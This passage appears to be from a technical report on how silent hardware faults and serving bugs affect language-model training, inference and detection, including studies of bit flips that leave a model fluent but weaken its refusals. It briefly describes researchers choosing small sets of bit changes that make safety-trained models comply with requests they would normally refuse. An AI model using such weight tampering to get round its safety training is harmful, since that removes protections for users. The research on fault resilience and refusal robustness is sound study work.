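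Dilution makes little difference to a very large error. If the top exponent bit flips instead, the value becomes 2<sup>118</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup>. Dividing that by 1,000 still leaves about 3 × 10<sup>32</sup>.

Training programs commonly apply gradient clipping next. They compute the norm of the whole gradient (the square root of the sum of the squares of all its entries) and, if it exceeds a threshold, often 1, multiply every entry by the threshold divided by the norm. Suppose one corrupted entry is 1,000,000 and the norm would otherwise be about 2. Clipping reduces the corrupted entry to about 1, but it also shrinks every correct entry to a millionth of its size. This prevents a huge change to the weights, but the update includes almost nothing that the other 999 machines computed.

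Altenbernd and colleagues found that an infinite norm is worse. Neither bfloat16 nor the standard 32-bit format can hold a number above about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so the square of any entry above about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> overflows to infinity. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by the threshold divided by infinity, which is 0, so the whole gradient becomes 0. They saw this happen on a single GPU and warn that in a large job, one faulty GPU could cancel the work thousands of others did in that step.

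Finally, an optimiser turns the gradient into an update. AdamW, a common one, keeps two running averages for each weight w: m, the average of the gradient g, and v, the average of its square. In slightly simplified form, with the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used:

1. m<sub>new</sub> = 0.9 m + 0.1 g
2. v<sub>new</sub> = 0.999 v + 0.001 g<sup>2</sup>
3. w<sub>new</sub> = w − η × m<sub>new</sub> / √v<sub>new</sub>

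Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far an update can move the weights. If g is enormous, m is about 0.1g and √v is about 0.032g, so the weight moves by about 3.2η however large g was. The damage outlasts that step because both averages still contain the bad value. For a few dozen steps, m keeps moving the weight the wrong way, and v makes later updates too small because it takes thousands of steps to fade. In a run without clipping, Altenbernd and colleagues saw v reach infinity, and training stalled.

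### Crashes, spikes and errors that fade

A single "not a number" value in one machine's gradient makes that entry of the average undefined on every machine. The norm of the averaged gradient is then undefined too, and clipping, which uses the norm to scale the gradient, makes all the other entries undefined. Many programs therefore skip the update whenever the loss is undefined or infinite. In Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, this worked as long as such steps were rare. The loss jumped and then returned to its normal path. When such steps were frequent, the program skipped so many updates that the model stopped learning and the loss climbed.

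Corrupted values that are still ordinary numbers can also cause a loss spike. In a ByteDance job on around 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues recorded sharp rises in the loss and the gradient norm. The curves returned to normal after the company removed the faulty GPU and resumed the run.

Loss spikes caused by a defective GPU are hard to reproduce. Zheng and colleagues describe ten ByteDance runs that started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in the first two, but the third and fourth showed nothing unusual. Four later runs spiked again, at different steps. A coding error would typically cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They stopped training and took the affected machines offline to confirm that one had a defective GPU.

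Other disturbances pass quickly. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the forward pass, the part of a step in which the model makes its predictions, the loss sometimes rose slightly and immediately fell back. Healthy training also produces small spikes like these. After a three-step fault in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, the loss rose gradually, then came down and settled slightly above its earlier level.

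### What real defective machines did

Injected faults may not resemble real ones, so Ma and colleagues' experiments on real faulty machines are especially useful. They paired each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with a healthy machine doing exactly the same training. At chosen points, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's to keep errors from accumulating and to see where they came from.

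The researchers first compared the outputs of individual blocks of the model, correcting the faulty machine's output after each block. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst, nearly 3% of the values from attention in the forward pass were wrong, while the mildest made fewer than one error per 100 trillion values. The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. On one machine, the average relative error among the wrong values reached almost 10<sup>13</sup>.

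Ma and colleagues then let errors build up over a single training step and compared the resulting gradients. The norm of the error was at most 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient, and on 12 of the machines it never exceeded 2%. This doesn't contradict the huge relative errors in individual values, since a small error can be large relative to a correct value that is almost zero.

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues corrected nothing. The loss curves looked the same as on the healthy machine, but the weights drifted steadily away from that machine's. One machine made no errors for 450 steps and then began to drift quickly. Most of the machines drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. The researchers conclude that corruption only pushes training onto a different path, and that the model's loss surface (how the loss varies with the weights)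 determines how fast the paths separate. If they are right, a harmless change such as adding numbers in a different order should produce similar drift, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of damage.

They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an openly published language model, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. On one set, CosmosQA, the model from the healthy machine answered 90.8% of the questions correctly, and the models from fourteen of the faulty machines scored within about one percentage point of that. These fourteen models gave different answers from the healthy machine's model on at most 6.2% of the questions. A model from a healthy run that used the training examples in a different random order gave different answers on 6.7%.

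The remaining machine produced a model that scored zero. Its loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, which left no time to recover, while two other machines had spikes in the middle and ended with good models. Zero is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. On the mathematics questions, the same machine's model scored 36.9%, close to the healthy machine's 37.2%.

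These experiments could exaggerate the harm in a large cluster, because each faulty machine trained the whole model alone, without healthy machines to dilute its errors. They could also understate it, because the comparisons kept the chips less busy than normal training does, which made some faults rarer.

### Stability and model size

The same defective hardware does more damage when training is less stable. In tests on 12 defective machines, a language model trained for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005 finished with a loss at most 0.17% higher than on a healthy machine. At ten times that learning rate, five of the defective machines did clearly worse than the healthy one, and training on one of them broke down completely after a spike at around step 2,000. Developers can't simply avoid the higher rate, because the healthy machine got its best result at that rate.

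Early training is particularly sensitive. Programs usually raise the learning rate gradually over the first steps, and the loss surface tends to be steeper during this warm-up. When the defective machines skipped the warm-up by starting from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, none finished more than 0.05% worse, even at the higher learning rate. But with different settings and a healthy checkpoint from step 3,000, five machines finished clearly worse, although the healthy machine trained smoothly over the same period.

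Model size had little effect on most of the machines, but one that made no errors on the standard model produced "not a number" values when the model's layers were about 2.7 times as wide. The run diverged after about 1,500 steps even though the affected steps were skipped. A wider model keeps the chip busier and can produce more extreme numbers, and either could explain the failure. This is a reason for caution about the experiments with injected faults, because nearly all of them use models far smaller than commercial ones.

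### Which calculations are most sensitive

Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the backward pass did much more harm than faults in the forward pass. Only backward faults produced extreme gradient norms, and they caused almost all of the measurable increases in final loss. The researchers then injected faults into two of the most sensitive backward calculations about once every 100 steps, for one to five steps at a time. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50 for a model with 60 million weights, 3.37 instead of 3.25 for one with 350 million, and 3.34 instead of 3.26 for one with 1.3 billion. The faulty runs ended with about the same loss that healthy runs had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. Recomputing suspicious steps removed the loss increase.

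Tyagi and colleagues separate harmful faults from mostly harmless ones differently. In the backward pass, each layer computes a gradient for its own weights and another that it passes to the layer before it. They found that faults in the weight gradients did little harm, whereas faults in the passed gradients or in the forward pass often crashed the run. They give dilution from averaging across GPUs as one reason, but in ordinary data-parallel training everything a GPU contributes goes through the same average. A more complete explanation may be that an error in one layer's weight gradient stays in that layer, while the other errors spread to the gradients of many layers.

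The studies probably disagree partly because they injected faults of different sizes. Altenbernd and colleagues altered single values going into a multiplication. Tyagi and colleagues injected error patterns copied from a simulated GPU, and these could cover a whole block of neighbouring values.

Xia and colleagues found that the forward-pass faults with the mildest immediate effect could do the most lasting damage. They trained two models of about 130 million weights each and corrupted 100,000 values in one part of one layer, in 1% of the steps. For each part, they measured the largest rise in the loss and the rise remaining at the end, about 800 to 950 steps after the start. They compared both with the differences between repeated healthy runs.

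The study's main finding is that faults in attention's queries and keys left the largest deviations in the final loss. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it and converts the matches into shares that add up to 1, which set how much of each token's value goes into the output. A corrupted value enters the output at full size, so the loss jumps, but later healthy updates mostly repair the damage. A corrupted query or key can change only the shares, so the output has an ordinary size and the loss barely moves, but the model learns from the wrong mixture of tokens.

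This pattern held when Xia and colleagues made faults ten times rarer, moved them to another layer or changed the number of corrupted values. Its practical importance is less clear. Repeated healthy runs of one model differed in final loss by less than 0.0005, so a deviation can exceed normal variation and still be too small for a user to notice. The runs were also short, and the deviation might shrink or grow over a full training run.

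### Damage under a normal loss curve

To test how much corruption could go unnoticed in the loss, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance altered 10% of the values in a model's calculations, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. At first the loss differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 0.1, or 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. The result for 1% changes isn't so surprising, because neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are up to 0.8% apart and training already works with that much rounding, but the 10% changes are well beyond rounding.

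When Zheng and colleagues recorded the intermediate values on a defective GPU, the first wrong values appeared well before the loss changed, so the last checkpoint before a loss spike may already be corrupted. Comparing the loss with that of another run is also inconclusive, because moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed its loss by more than a defective GPU did.

Models with similar losses can behave differently. Xia and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights and injected corrupted values 813 times, ten at a time. Its final loss was only 0.017 higher than an uncorrupted model's, but the two models' first choices for the next token differed in 5.8% of cases. Some of these differences would be harmless, for example where two tokens were almost equally likely.

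### Does training heal itself?

Meta (2025) says that training recovers from hardware errors on its own only in limited cases, though it acknowledges that recovery is a common expectation. Many engineers hold this expectation, and it is reasonable because training is noisy anyway, clipping limits extreme gradients, averaging dilutes one machine's mistakes, and each later step moves the weights towards a lower loss from wherever they are.

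How much a fault harms training depends heavily on how often it occurs. Altenbernd and colleagues injected the same kind of fault at four different rates while training their smallest model for 1,000 steps. Runs without injected faults reached a loss of 4.30.

| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| Every step | 7.38 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |

Tyagi and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the claim, with 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which had a simulated permanent fault that corrupted anything from 0.1% to 100% of the steps. They judged the finished models by perplexity, a measure derived from the loss that is roughly the number of words the model is hesitating between. Healthy models scored 28.54, with natural variation of up to 1%, so a larger difference counted as a change in quality.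 The results for the smaller model were:

| Number format | Quality unchanged | Quality changed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues found that perplexity stayed normal when a fault affected up to 1% of steps and began to worsen at 5%. They call this remarkable resilience, though the percentages depend on the fault rates they chose to test and don't predict what a real cluster would experience. Even with a fault in every step, the median 16-bit model had a perplexity of 28.58, but the worst 5% were above 192, so an average is a poor guide to the risk to a single expensive run.

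Typical defective chips seem to fail much less often than the simulated ones. If a training step takes ten seconds, the median defective accelerator in Google's fleet would corrupt about one step in 400,000, far below the rates at which Tyagi and colleagues saw harm. Chips that fail in bursts or at nearly every step are more dangerous, as are rare faults that occur at a bad moment.

Even when the loss recovers, the weights may not. In the runs Tyagi and colleagues tracked, the distance from the healthy weights kept growing after the faults began, although it stayed close to zero at the lowest fault rates. Models whose loss had recovered, or had never visibly changed, still scored lower than healthy ones on two language tests. This evidence would be stronger if the models were larger. But Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models mostly kept their accuracy, which suggests that different weights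 often work just as well.

The self-healing claim is therefore mostly right about the loss when faults are rare and training is stable, but the model does not end up the same as it would have without the fault.

### Evaluation before and after further training

Corruption that occurs before the final checkpoint is already in the model that evaluators test, so if it has made the model worse at mathematics or more willing to give dangerous advice, their tests can detect that. The model loses some quality, and nobody can reproduce its weights exactly by repeating the run on healthy machines. This makes it harder for an auditor to check a developer's account of the training by rerunning part of it, because a mismatch could come from a hardware fault even if the account is true.

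An evaluation can't detect corruption from training that happens after it. A developer who had tested Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned it on the worst machine in Ma and colleagues' study would have had good scores for a model that could no longer answer the CosmosQA questions. That failure would be obvious to anyone who tried the model, but a smaller change in its answers might not be. Evaluators can cover this risk, and the similar risk from converting the weights, by testing the converted weights after the last round of training.

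## Could corruption change how a trained model behaves?

Hardware faults can change the behaviour of a model that has already passed its evaluation. When researchers flip one random bit while a language model is running, its output usually stays the same. Sometimes the model gives a different but fluent answer, and occasionally it produces nonsense.

Researchers have measured these effects mostly on models with fewer than ten billion weights, by injecting faults rather than running the models on defective chips. There is much less evidence on whether a random fault could weaken safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. The most direct measurement covers 89 mild medical requests to one model, so any conclusion about dangerous requests is an inference.

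### How many answers a fault can reach

A weight that changes in a server's memory stays wrong until the server reloads the model, so it can affect every answer from that replica. A defective arithmetic unit affects only answers whose calculations trigger its flaw, and a user who asks again may reach a healthy replica and get the right answer. A one-off calculation error affects only the answer the model is writing at the time.

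ECC repairs single-bit changes in memory, so a lasting wrong weight usually requires a larger memory error, a failure of the ECC itself or a bad copy of the file. The harm from a defective chip depends on how often it fails. The median defective accelerator in Google's fleet failed about once per 1,100 hours. At that rate, a chip in a replica writing 1,000 answers an hour would disturb about one answer in 1.1 million. A chip that fails at nearly every calculation could spoil most of its replica's answers.

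### How one wrong token changes the rest

A small hardware error, like the rounding differences between healthy machines, can change the next token when two candidates are nearly tied. Suppose "rises" has a probability of 41% and "falls" has 40%. If the error reverses their order, the model goes on to explain why something falls. If the probabilities were 95% and 2%, the same error would not change the token.

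The model continues from any wrong token it produces, so an error in a single calculation can alter the rest of the text. In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) found that bit flips mostly changed answers in which the margin, their term for the gap between the two best candidate tokens, was very narrow at some point.

Errors early in a model's output tend to do more harm than later ones. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three language models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. In mathematics and coding tasks, the models recovered less often from errors in the first few tokens than from later ones. In multiple-choice tests, where the first token was the answer, errors after that token made almost no difference.

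Some later tokens are also critical. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth token, from the 4th to the 64th. Nearly all the answers stayed correct at most positions, but accuracy fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suggest that such tokens are numbers used in the calculation or turning points in the argument, where an error would be harder to recover from than one in a word like "the".

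### How often the output changes

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual GPU instructions while running six small models, the largest with 3.2 billion weights. A single random flip had no effect on the output in 78% of runs, and most of the other runs crashed or ended in a detected error. With eight flips per run, only about 14% of runs were unaffected. In a separate set of 18,000 single-flip runs, they found 200 silent corruptions, or about 1%. They counted any changed token as a corruption, so the share of wrong answers could be lower.

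*Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study, with more than 13 million injected faults, mostly in models with seven or eight billion weights. Each run had one fault, which changed one or two bits in a calculation or two bits in a stored weight. Scores fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% in the worst case. ECC normally catches two-bit memory errors, so the results for stored weights apply only to errors it misses.

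Accuracy scores can also miss some of the damage. Sun and colleagues found that generated text had deteriorated noticeably even where the models seemed resilient judging by their scores. For example, a summary can still contain the right key words when its sentences have become clumsy or confused.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights of small reasoning and coding models to see what the wrong text looks like. The error rates ranged from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. They sorted the bad outputs into four kinds: malformed or repeated tokens, mixtures of languages, fluent text with faulty logic, and answers that stopped too early. Faulty logic was the most common kind at low error rates, and malformed tokens were the most common at high ones. In coding tasks, every bad output was nonsense once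 the rate exceeded one bit in a billion, which is about 110 flips in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights.

The finding about faulty logic is weaker at the lowest rates. One bit in a trillion is about 0.1 flips for a model of that size, so most of those runs would have contained no fault. The models were also solving hard competition problems, so some of the faulty logic was probably mistakes they would have made without any corruption.

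### Which bits, formats and layers matter

Huang and colleagues' results for different bit positions suggest that most of the 2% average loss comes from a few runs that fail badly, rather than from every run getting slightly worse.

Without faults, the researchers' smallest model scored 84.0% on a set of yes-or-no questions. It used 16-bit floating point, which has five exponent bits, and flipping the top one multiplies or divides an ordinary value by 65,536. When the researchers always flipped that bit, accuracy fell to 62.8%, a loss of about 21 points. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower average accuracy by about 1.3 points. The measured loss from flips at random positions was also 1.3 points, so this one bit could account for nearly all of the harm.

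Of the formats that Huang and colleagues compared, models using quantised integers recovered best, followed by those using 16-bit floating point, 32-bit floating point and then bfloat16. Flipping the top exponent bit of a bfloat16 value changes it by a factor of 2<sup>128</sup>. The 32-bit format has the same range, but a random flip hits its top exponent bit only one time in 32, compared with one time in 16 for bfloat16, which may be why it did better. A single flip in an 8-bit integer can move the value by at most about half of the available range.

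Chai and colleagues found the same pattern in 32-bit registers, which hold numbers during a calculation. Flipping the top exponent bit silently changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with roughly 1% or less for the lower bits. In one case, a flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10<sup>37</sup>, and the error spread through later calculations. Flipping the sign bit mattered much less because later steps often masked the change.

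Real defects may behave differently from single bit flips. In the gate-level simulation described earlier, defects seldom changed exponent bits but could corrupt many values at once. Single-flip experiments could therefore overstate the harm from each wrong value and understate the number of wrong values, so the percentages above don't translate directly into a failure rate for defective chips.

The location of a fault also matters. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when the error was in the last three or four layers, where few calculations remain to dilute it. The difference was small, about one or two percentage points on one science test. Chai and colleagues found the final output layer the most vulnerable component. In their smallest Qwen model, more than 18% of the errors that reached this layer changed the output, compared with about 2% or less for the layers that rescale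 values. But the first layer was the weak point in one of their Llama models, so protecting only the last layers would not be enough.

### Long reasoning, experts and stored attention

Long reasoning gives an error more time to spread, but it also gives the model a chance to correct itself. Sun and colleagues found that corruption reduced performance more on tasks requiring complex reasoning than on simple ones. They also found that models were more reliable on reasoning tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps instead of answering directly, because they could recover from a corrupted token. These results are compatible, since the first compares different tasks and the second compares two ways of doing the same task.

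The evidence on mixture-of-experts models conflicts. In these models, a small component called a router sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks, or experts. A changed weight in an unused expert does no harm. Huang and colleagues tested a 42-billion-weight model of this kind, which used only 20% to 30% of its experts on the test questions. A flipped weight lowered its score on the science test by 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a smaller ordinary model from the same series.

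Sun and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice tasks, where their mixture-of-experts model was more vulnerable than the ordinary one. They attribute this to faults that change which experts the router selects. The mixture-of-experts model was more reliable when generating longer text. Huang and colleagues also found the router highly sensitive, but it contained less than 0.1% of their model's weights, so a random bit flip would rarely hit it. The two studies used different models and different faults, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

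A fault can also damage the KV cache, where a model stores the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. A wrong value in this cache can affect the rest of the answer. Huang and colleagues found the cache less sensitive than the weights on average, with single flips lowering accuracy on the science test by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. But sensitivity varied widely between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with faults in layer 8 and 73.3% with faults in layer 9.

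Some servers share part of this cache between users. Many applications begin every conversation with the same system prompt, which contains instructions the user doesn't see, and the server can process it once and reuse the stored result for all requests. A single wrong value in that result can affect every request that uses the prompt, even though the weights are intact. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from a large provider in which requests kept reusing some system-prompt blocks for up to 20 hours.

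### Measuring the importance of each weight

Chip designers can't practically protect every part of a model equally, so they need to know where an error would matter most. *PVF* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, proposes a measure called the parameter vulnerability factor. It is the probability that corrupting a particular part of a model will turn a correct output into an incorrect one.

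To calculate the factor, engineers choose a part of the model, flip a random bit in it, run the model on a test input and compare the output with the correct answer. They repeat this N times with different flips and inputs. If D correct outputs become incorrect, the factor is D/N.

Jiao and colleagues ran a million such trials for each part of a recommendation model, which predicts whether a person will click on something. A single flip in the model's final layers made the prediction wrong 0.4% of the time, and 128 flips made it wrong 40% of the time. In most of the model's embedding tables, which store numbers describing users and items, a single flip made the prediction wrong less than 0.0001% of the time. The model reads only a few entries from these tables for each prediction, so it usually doesn't read the damaged one.

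The factor assumes that the fault has already hit the part in question, so engineers must multiply it by the probability of a hit to estimate the overall risk. The final layers held only about 0.06% of the recommendation model's weights, so a random flip anywhere in the model would hit them and change a prediction about twice in a million times.

In a small text classifier, the weights that produce attention's values were more vulnerable to corruption than those that produce its queries and keys. This fits the finding from training that a corrupted value enters the output at full size. Meta used the factor to decide how to handle errors in its own AI chip. An evaluator could adapt it to safety by counting an output as incorrect whenever the model complies with a request it would normally refuse. The paper's case studies cover recommendations, images and text classification, so they don't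 show how vulnerable refusals are to corruption.

Even within one layer, some weights matter far more than others. A layer multiplies each weight by an input, so an error in the weight changes the result by

error in the result = input × error in the weight.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) traced some rare collapses of a small language model to weights that shared one unusually large input. That input reached about 6, while neighbouring inputs typically stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so the same error in a weight did at least 30 times as much damage there. The trials flipped about three bits in every 10,000, far more than a hardware fault normally would.

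In some models, a few individual weights are each critical. Researchers call these super weights and test them by setting them to zero. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that super weights were critical in two openly published OLMo models, one with about one billion weights and the other with about seven billion. But zeroing the weights with the largest values had no effect in other tests, and the paper concludes that size alone can't identify super weights. Their importance depends on their connection to unusually large values inside the model.

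Corrupting a single super weight can cripple a model, at least in some model families, but a random fault is unlikely to hit one. If a model with seven billion weights had ten super weights, a random bit flip would land on one about once in 700 million times. The flip would also have to change the weight's value enough to matter.

### Could refusals fail while fluency survives?

Corruption would be worse for safety if it left a model that still writes well but no longer refuses when it should. A model that loses its fluency is useless but unlikely to give anyone dangerous instructions.

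Yamamoto and Matsuura tested something close to this on Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They flipped one bit at a time in the shared cache of a system prompt, at 30 randomly chosen places. They flipped only the highest fraction bit and the sign bit, because earlier tests showed that flips there leave the text fluent. The prompt told the model to act as a support assistant for a software company and to decline requests for medical advice. They then compared the answers with those from the intact cache, counting only requests the model had originally handled correctly.

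| Task (highest fraction bit flipped) | Answers that changed | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of changes that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 13% | 0.29% | 2.3% |
| Trivia questions | 0.53% | 0.31% | 59% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning | 64% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Declining medical requests | 17% | 0.45% (12 of 2,670) | about 3% |

In the 12 failed refusals, the model first declined, as instructed, but then made a medical claim. One response linked a stiff neck to the person's pillow or sleeping position, and another said that redness can indicate an infection that needs treatment. The text stayed fluent and kept the required format. Flipping the sign bit instead caused nine failures of the same kind.

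This is direct evidence that a corrupted model can fail to refuse a request while still writing fluently. Eleven of the 30 flips caused at least one failure, but all the failures came from the same two of the 89 requests. With random sampling, the intact model also sometimes gave unsuitable answers to these two requests. The flips therefore seem to have exposed an existing weakness rather than removed the model's general tendency to refuse.

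The experiment can't show that a bit flip is worse for refusals than ordinary numerical noise. Changing which requests the server processed together also altered 17% of the refusals, and none became wrong. But the experiment included only one such comparison for each of the 89 requests. A failure rate of 0.45% would produce about 0.4 failures on average in that many comparisons, so seeing none is unsurprising. The difference is clearer for the reasoning questions, where 3.8% of correct answers became wrong after a flip, compared with 1.5% after a change in grouping.

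The medical requests are also a limited test of safety because the model was following an instruction in its prompt, and the flips damaged the stored version of that prompt. A refusal to help with a weapon normally comes from training, which shapes the weights. It may be more robust than an instruction not to discuss stiff necks, or it may fail differently.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, provide indirect evidence. They damaged eight models in several random ways, such as adding noise to the weights or setting some weights to zero, and found that short-answer abilities failed in nearly the same order each time. Abilities with a small gap between the right answer and the best wrong one tended to fail first. Answers that had to follow an exact template failed early, and the capitals of well-known countries failed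 last.

One behaviour can therefore disappear while others remain. If refusals follow the same rule, a model would stop refusing borderline requests before obviously dangerous ones, which fits the two medical cases. This is an inference, because Wang and Bagci's results come from tasks such as recalling facts, arithmetic and copying. The order also didn't hold for long-form tasks, and their experiments damaged the models much more heavily than a few bit flips would.

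### Random faults and chosen ones

Researchers have also found small sets of bit changes that make safety-trained models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Because the researchers chose these changes deliberately, their results are weak evidence of how often a random fault would have the same effect.

A model with eight billion weights in bfloat16 has about 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits. If only one set of five flips worked, five random flips would match it about once in 3 × 10<sup>53</sup> attempts. There may be a great many working sets, which would improve the odds, but a search that stops at the first one doesn't reveal how many there are.

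Researchers can estimate the odds directly by running random trials. If they injected 10,000 independent random faults and saw no failed refusals, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. This estimate would have little practical use unless the faults and requests were realistic. A low rate would also offer no protection against an attacker who can choose which bits to change.

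### Meta's warning about policies

Meta says that corruptions during inference, the stage at which a trained model answers users, "can bypass policies related to privacy or integrity". The only reason it gives is that the corruptions are not constrained by boundaries. It doesn't describe an actual case or say how often this happens. A Meta engineer also contributed to the paper by Angione and colleagues, but that contribution is about training and doesn't support the claim.

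The warning is still plausible. A company may enforce a policy with a separate classifier that decides whether to allow a piece of content, and a fault can change that decision. In the same paper, Angione and colleagues flipped single bits in the weights of two image classifiers on a simulated accelerator. The flips changed one classifier's answer in 2.5% of runs and the other's in 2.3%. A fault in a content filter could let a forbidden item through or block a permitted one, but these figures are for image classification, and Meta has published no equivalent figure for its policies.

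## Would anyone notice that a deployed model had changed?

Users and operators would quickly notice a change that spoiled every answer, but a change that affects a small share of requests can go undetected for weeks. In the best-documented case, bugs at Anthropic made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, and the company's evaluations, including its safety evaluations, did not reveal the problem.

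### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic serves Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three bugs whose effects overlapped. All were faults in software or configuration, not in the chips.

From 5 August, one bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming option that let users submit up to a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common. Follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server, so the same people kept getting worse answers. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. On Amazon's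 service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused another bug. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The remaining bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. To choose each token, the server keeps only the most probable candidates and picks one of them at random. Claude computed the probabilities in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32-bit arithmetic. Different steps could then rank different tokens highest. Engineers had worked around a related symptom in December 2024, and in August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing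 it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results.

| Bug | Models | Dates in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix fully in place by 18 September | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour |
| Rare tokens made likely | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August (Opus), 25 August to 2 September (Sonnet) | Not published |
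| Likely tokens dropped | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August until early September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus 3) | Not published |

Willison (2025) quotes an earlier notice in which Anthropic said that an update to its serving software had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the bug that made rare tokens likely. If that bug was the cause, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

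McAllister gives several reasons for the slow diagnosis. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few bad tokens may not change a benchmark score. Anthropic didn't run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems that served users. An evaluation that always reaches a correctly configured server also can't detect a routing error. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change, partly because the three bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware.

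The software engineer Mike Hearn, quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), criticised an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against known answers. His criticism is fair for the token-selection bug, since a unit test of that step could have compared the approximate method with an exact one. Unit tests wouldn't have helped with the misrouted requests, because each server was working as configured.

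A chip that silently corrupts data would look much the same from outside as these bugs did. Anthropic traced none of the bugs to the weights, so comparing weight files would not have found them. The token-selection bug came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on, much like the faults in ByteDance's GPUs. The bugs also affected far more requests than one defective chip normally could.

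### Incidents in 2026

Several companies have since published similar accounts. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, investigated garbled and repetitive answers from its GLM-5 models, according to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem in a standard test set-up. When they imitated the live service and increased the load, the fault appeared in three to five requests per 10,000. The main cause was a timing error that let one request's data overwrite part of another's KV cache.

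A fault at the cloud company Cloudflare occurred only when a prompt exceeded a certain length, so no number of shorter test prompts would have revealed it. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Cloudflare accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens for the model GLM-5.3, although the machines running it had cache space for only 681,280. Cloudflare knew about the gap but expected the serving software to reject longer prompts. Instead, between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 answers contained text from other customers' requests. An outside security researcher reported the problem.

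A model can also behave differently when its weights and servers are both fine. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. Engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and unit tests. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

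OpenAI found a hardware fault in a database that ChatGPT searches, rather than in a model. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes crashes that no ordinary software bug seemed able to explain. Engineers first studied a few crashes closely and wrongly ruled out hardware, because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They then analysed every crash record from the previous year and found two unrelated problems: an old software bug that affected many machines, and a single physical machine whose processor corrupted its own registers. Several weeks of stress tests failed to reproduce the hardware fault, but that group of crashes stopped once the engineers removed the machine.

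Bronson's team had a record of each crash that engineers could trace to a particular machine. A company serving a language model may lack such records, because a wrong answer doesn't crash anything. The operator has to record which replica produced each answer and then work out which answers were wrong.

### How a large fleet hides one bad replica

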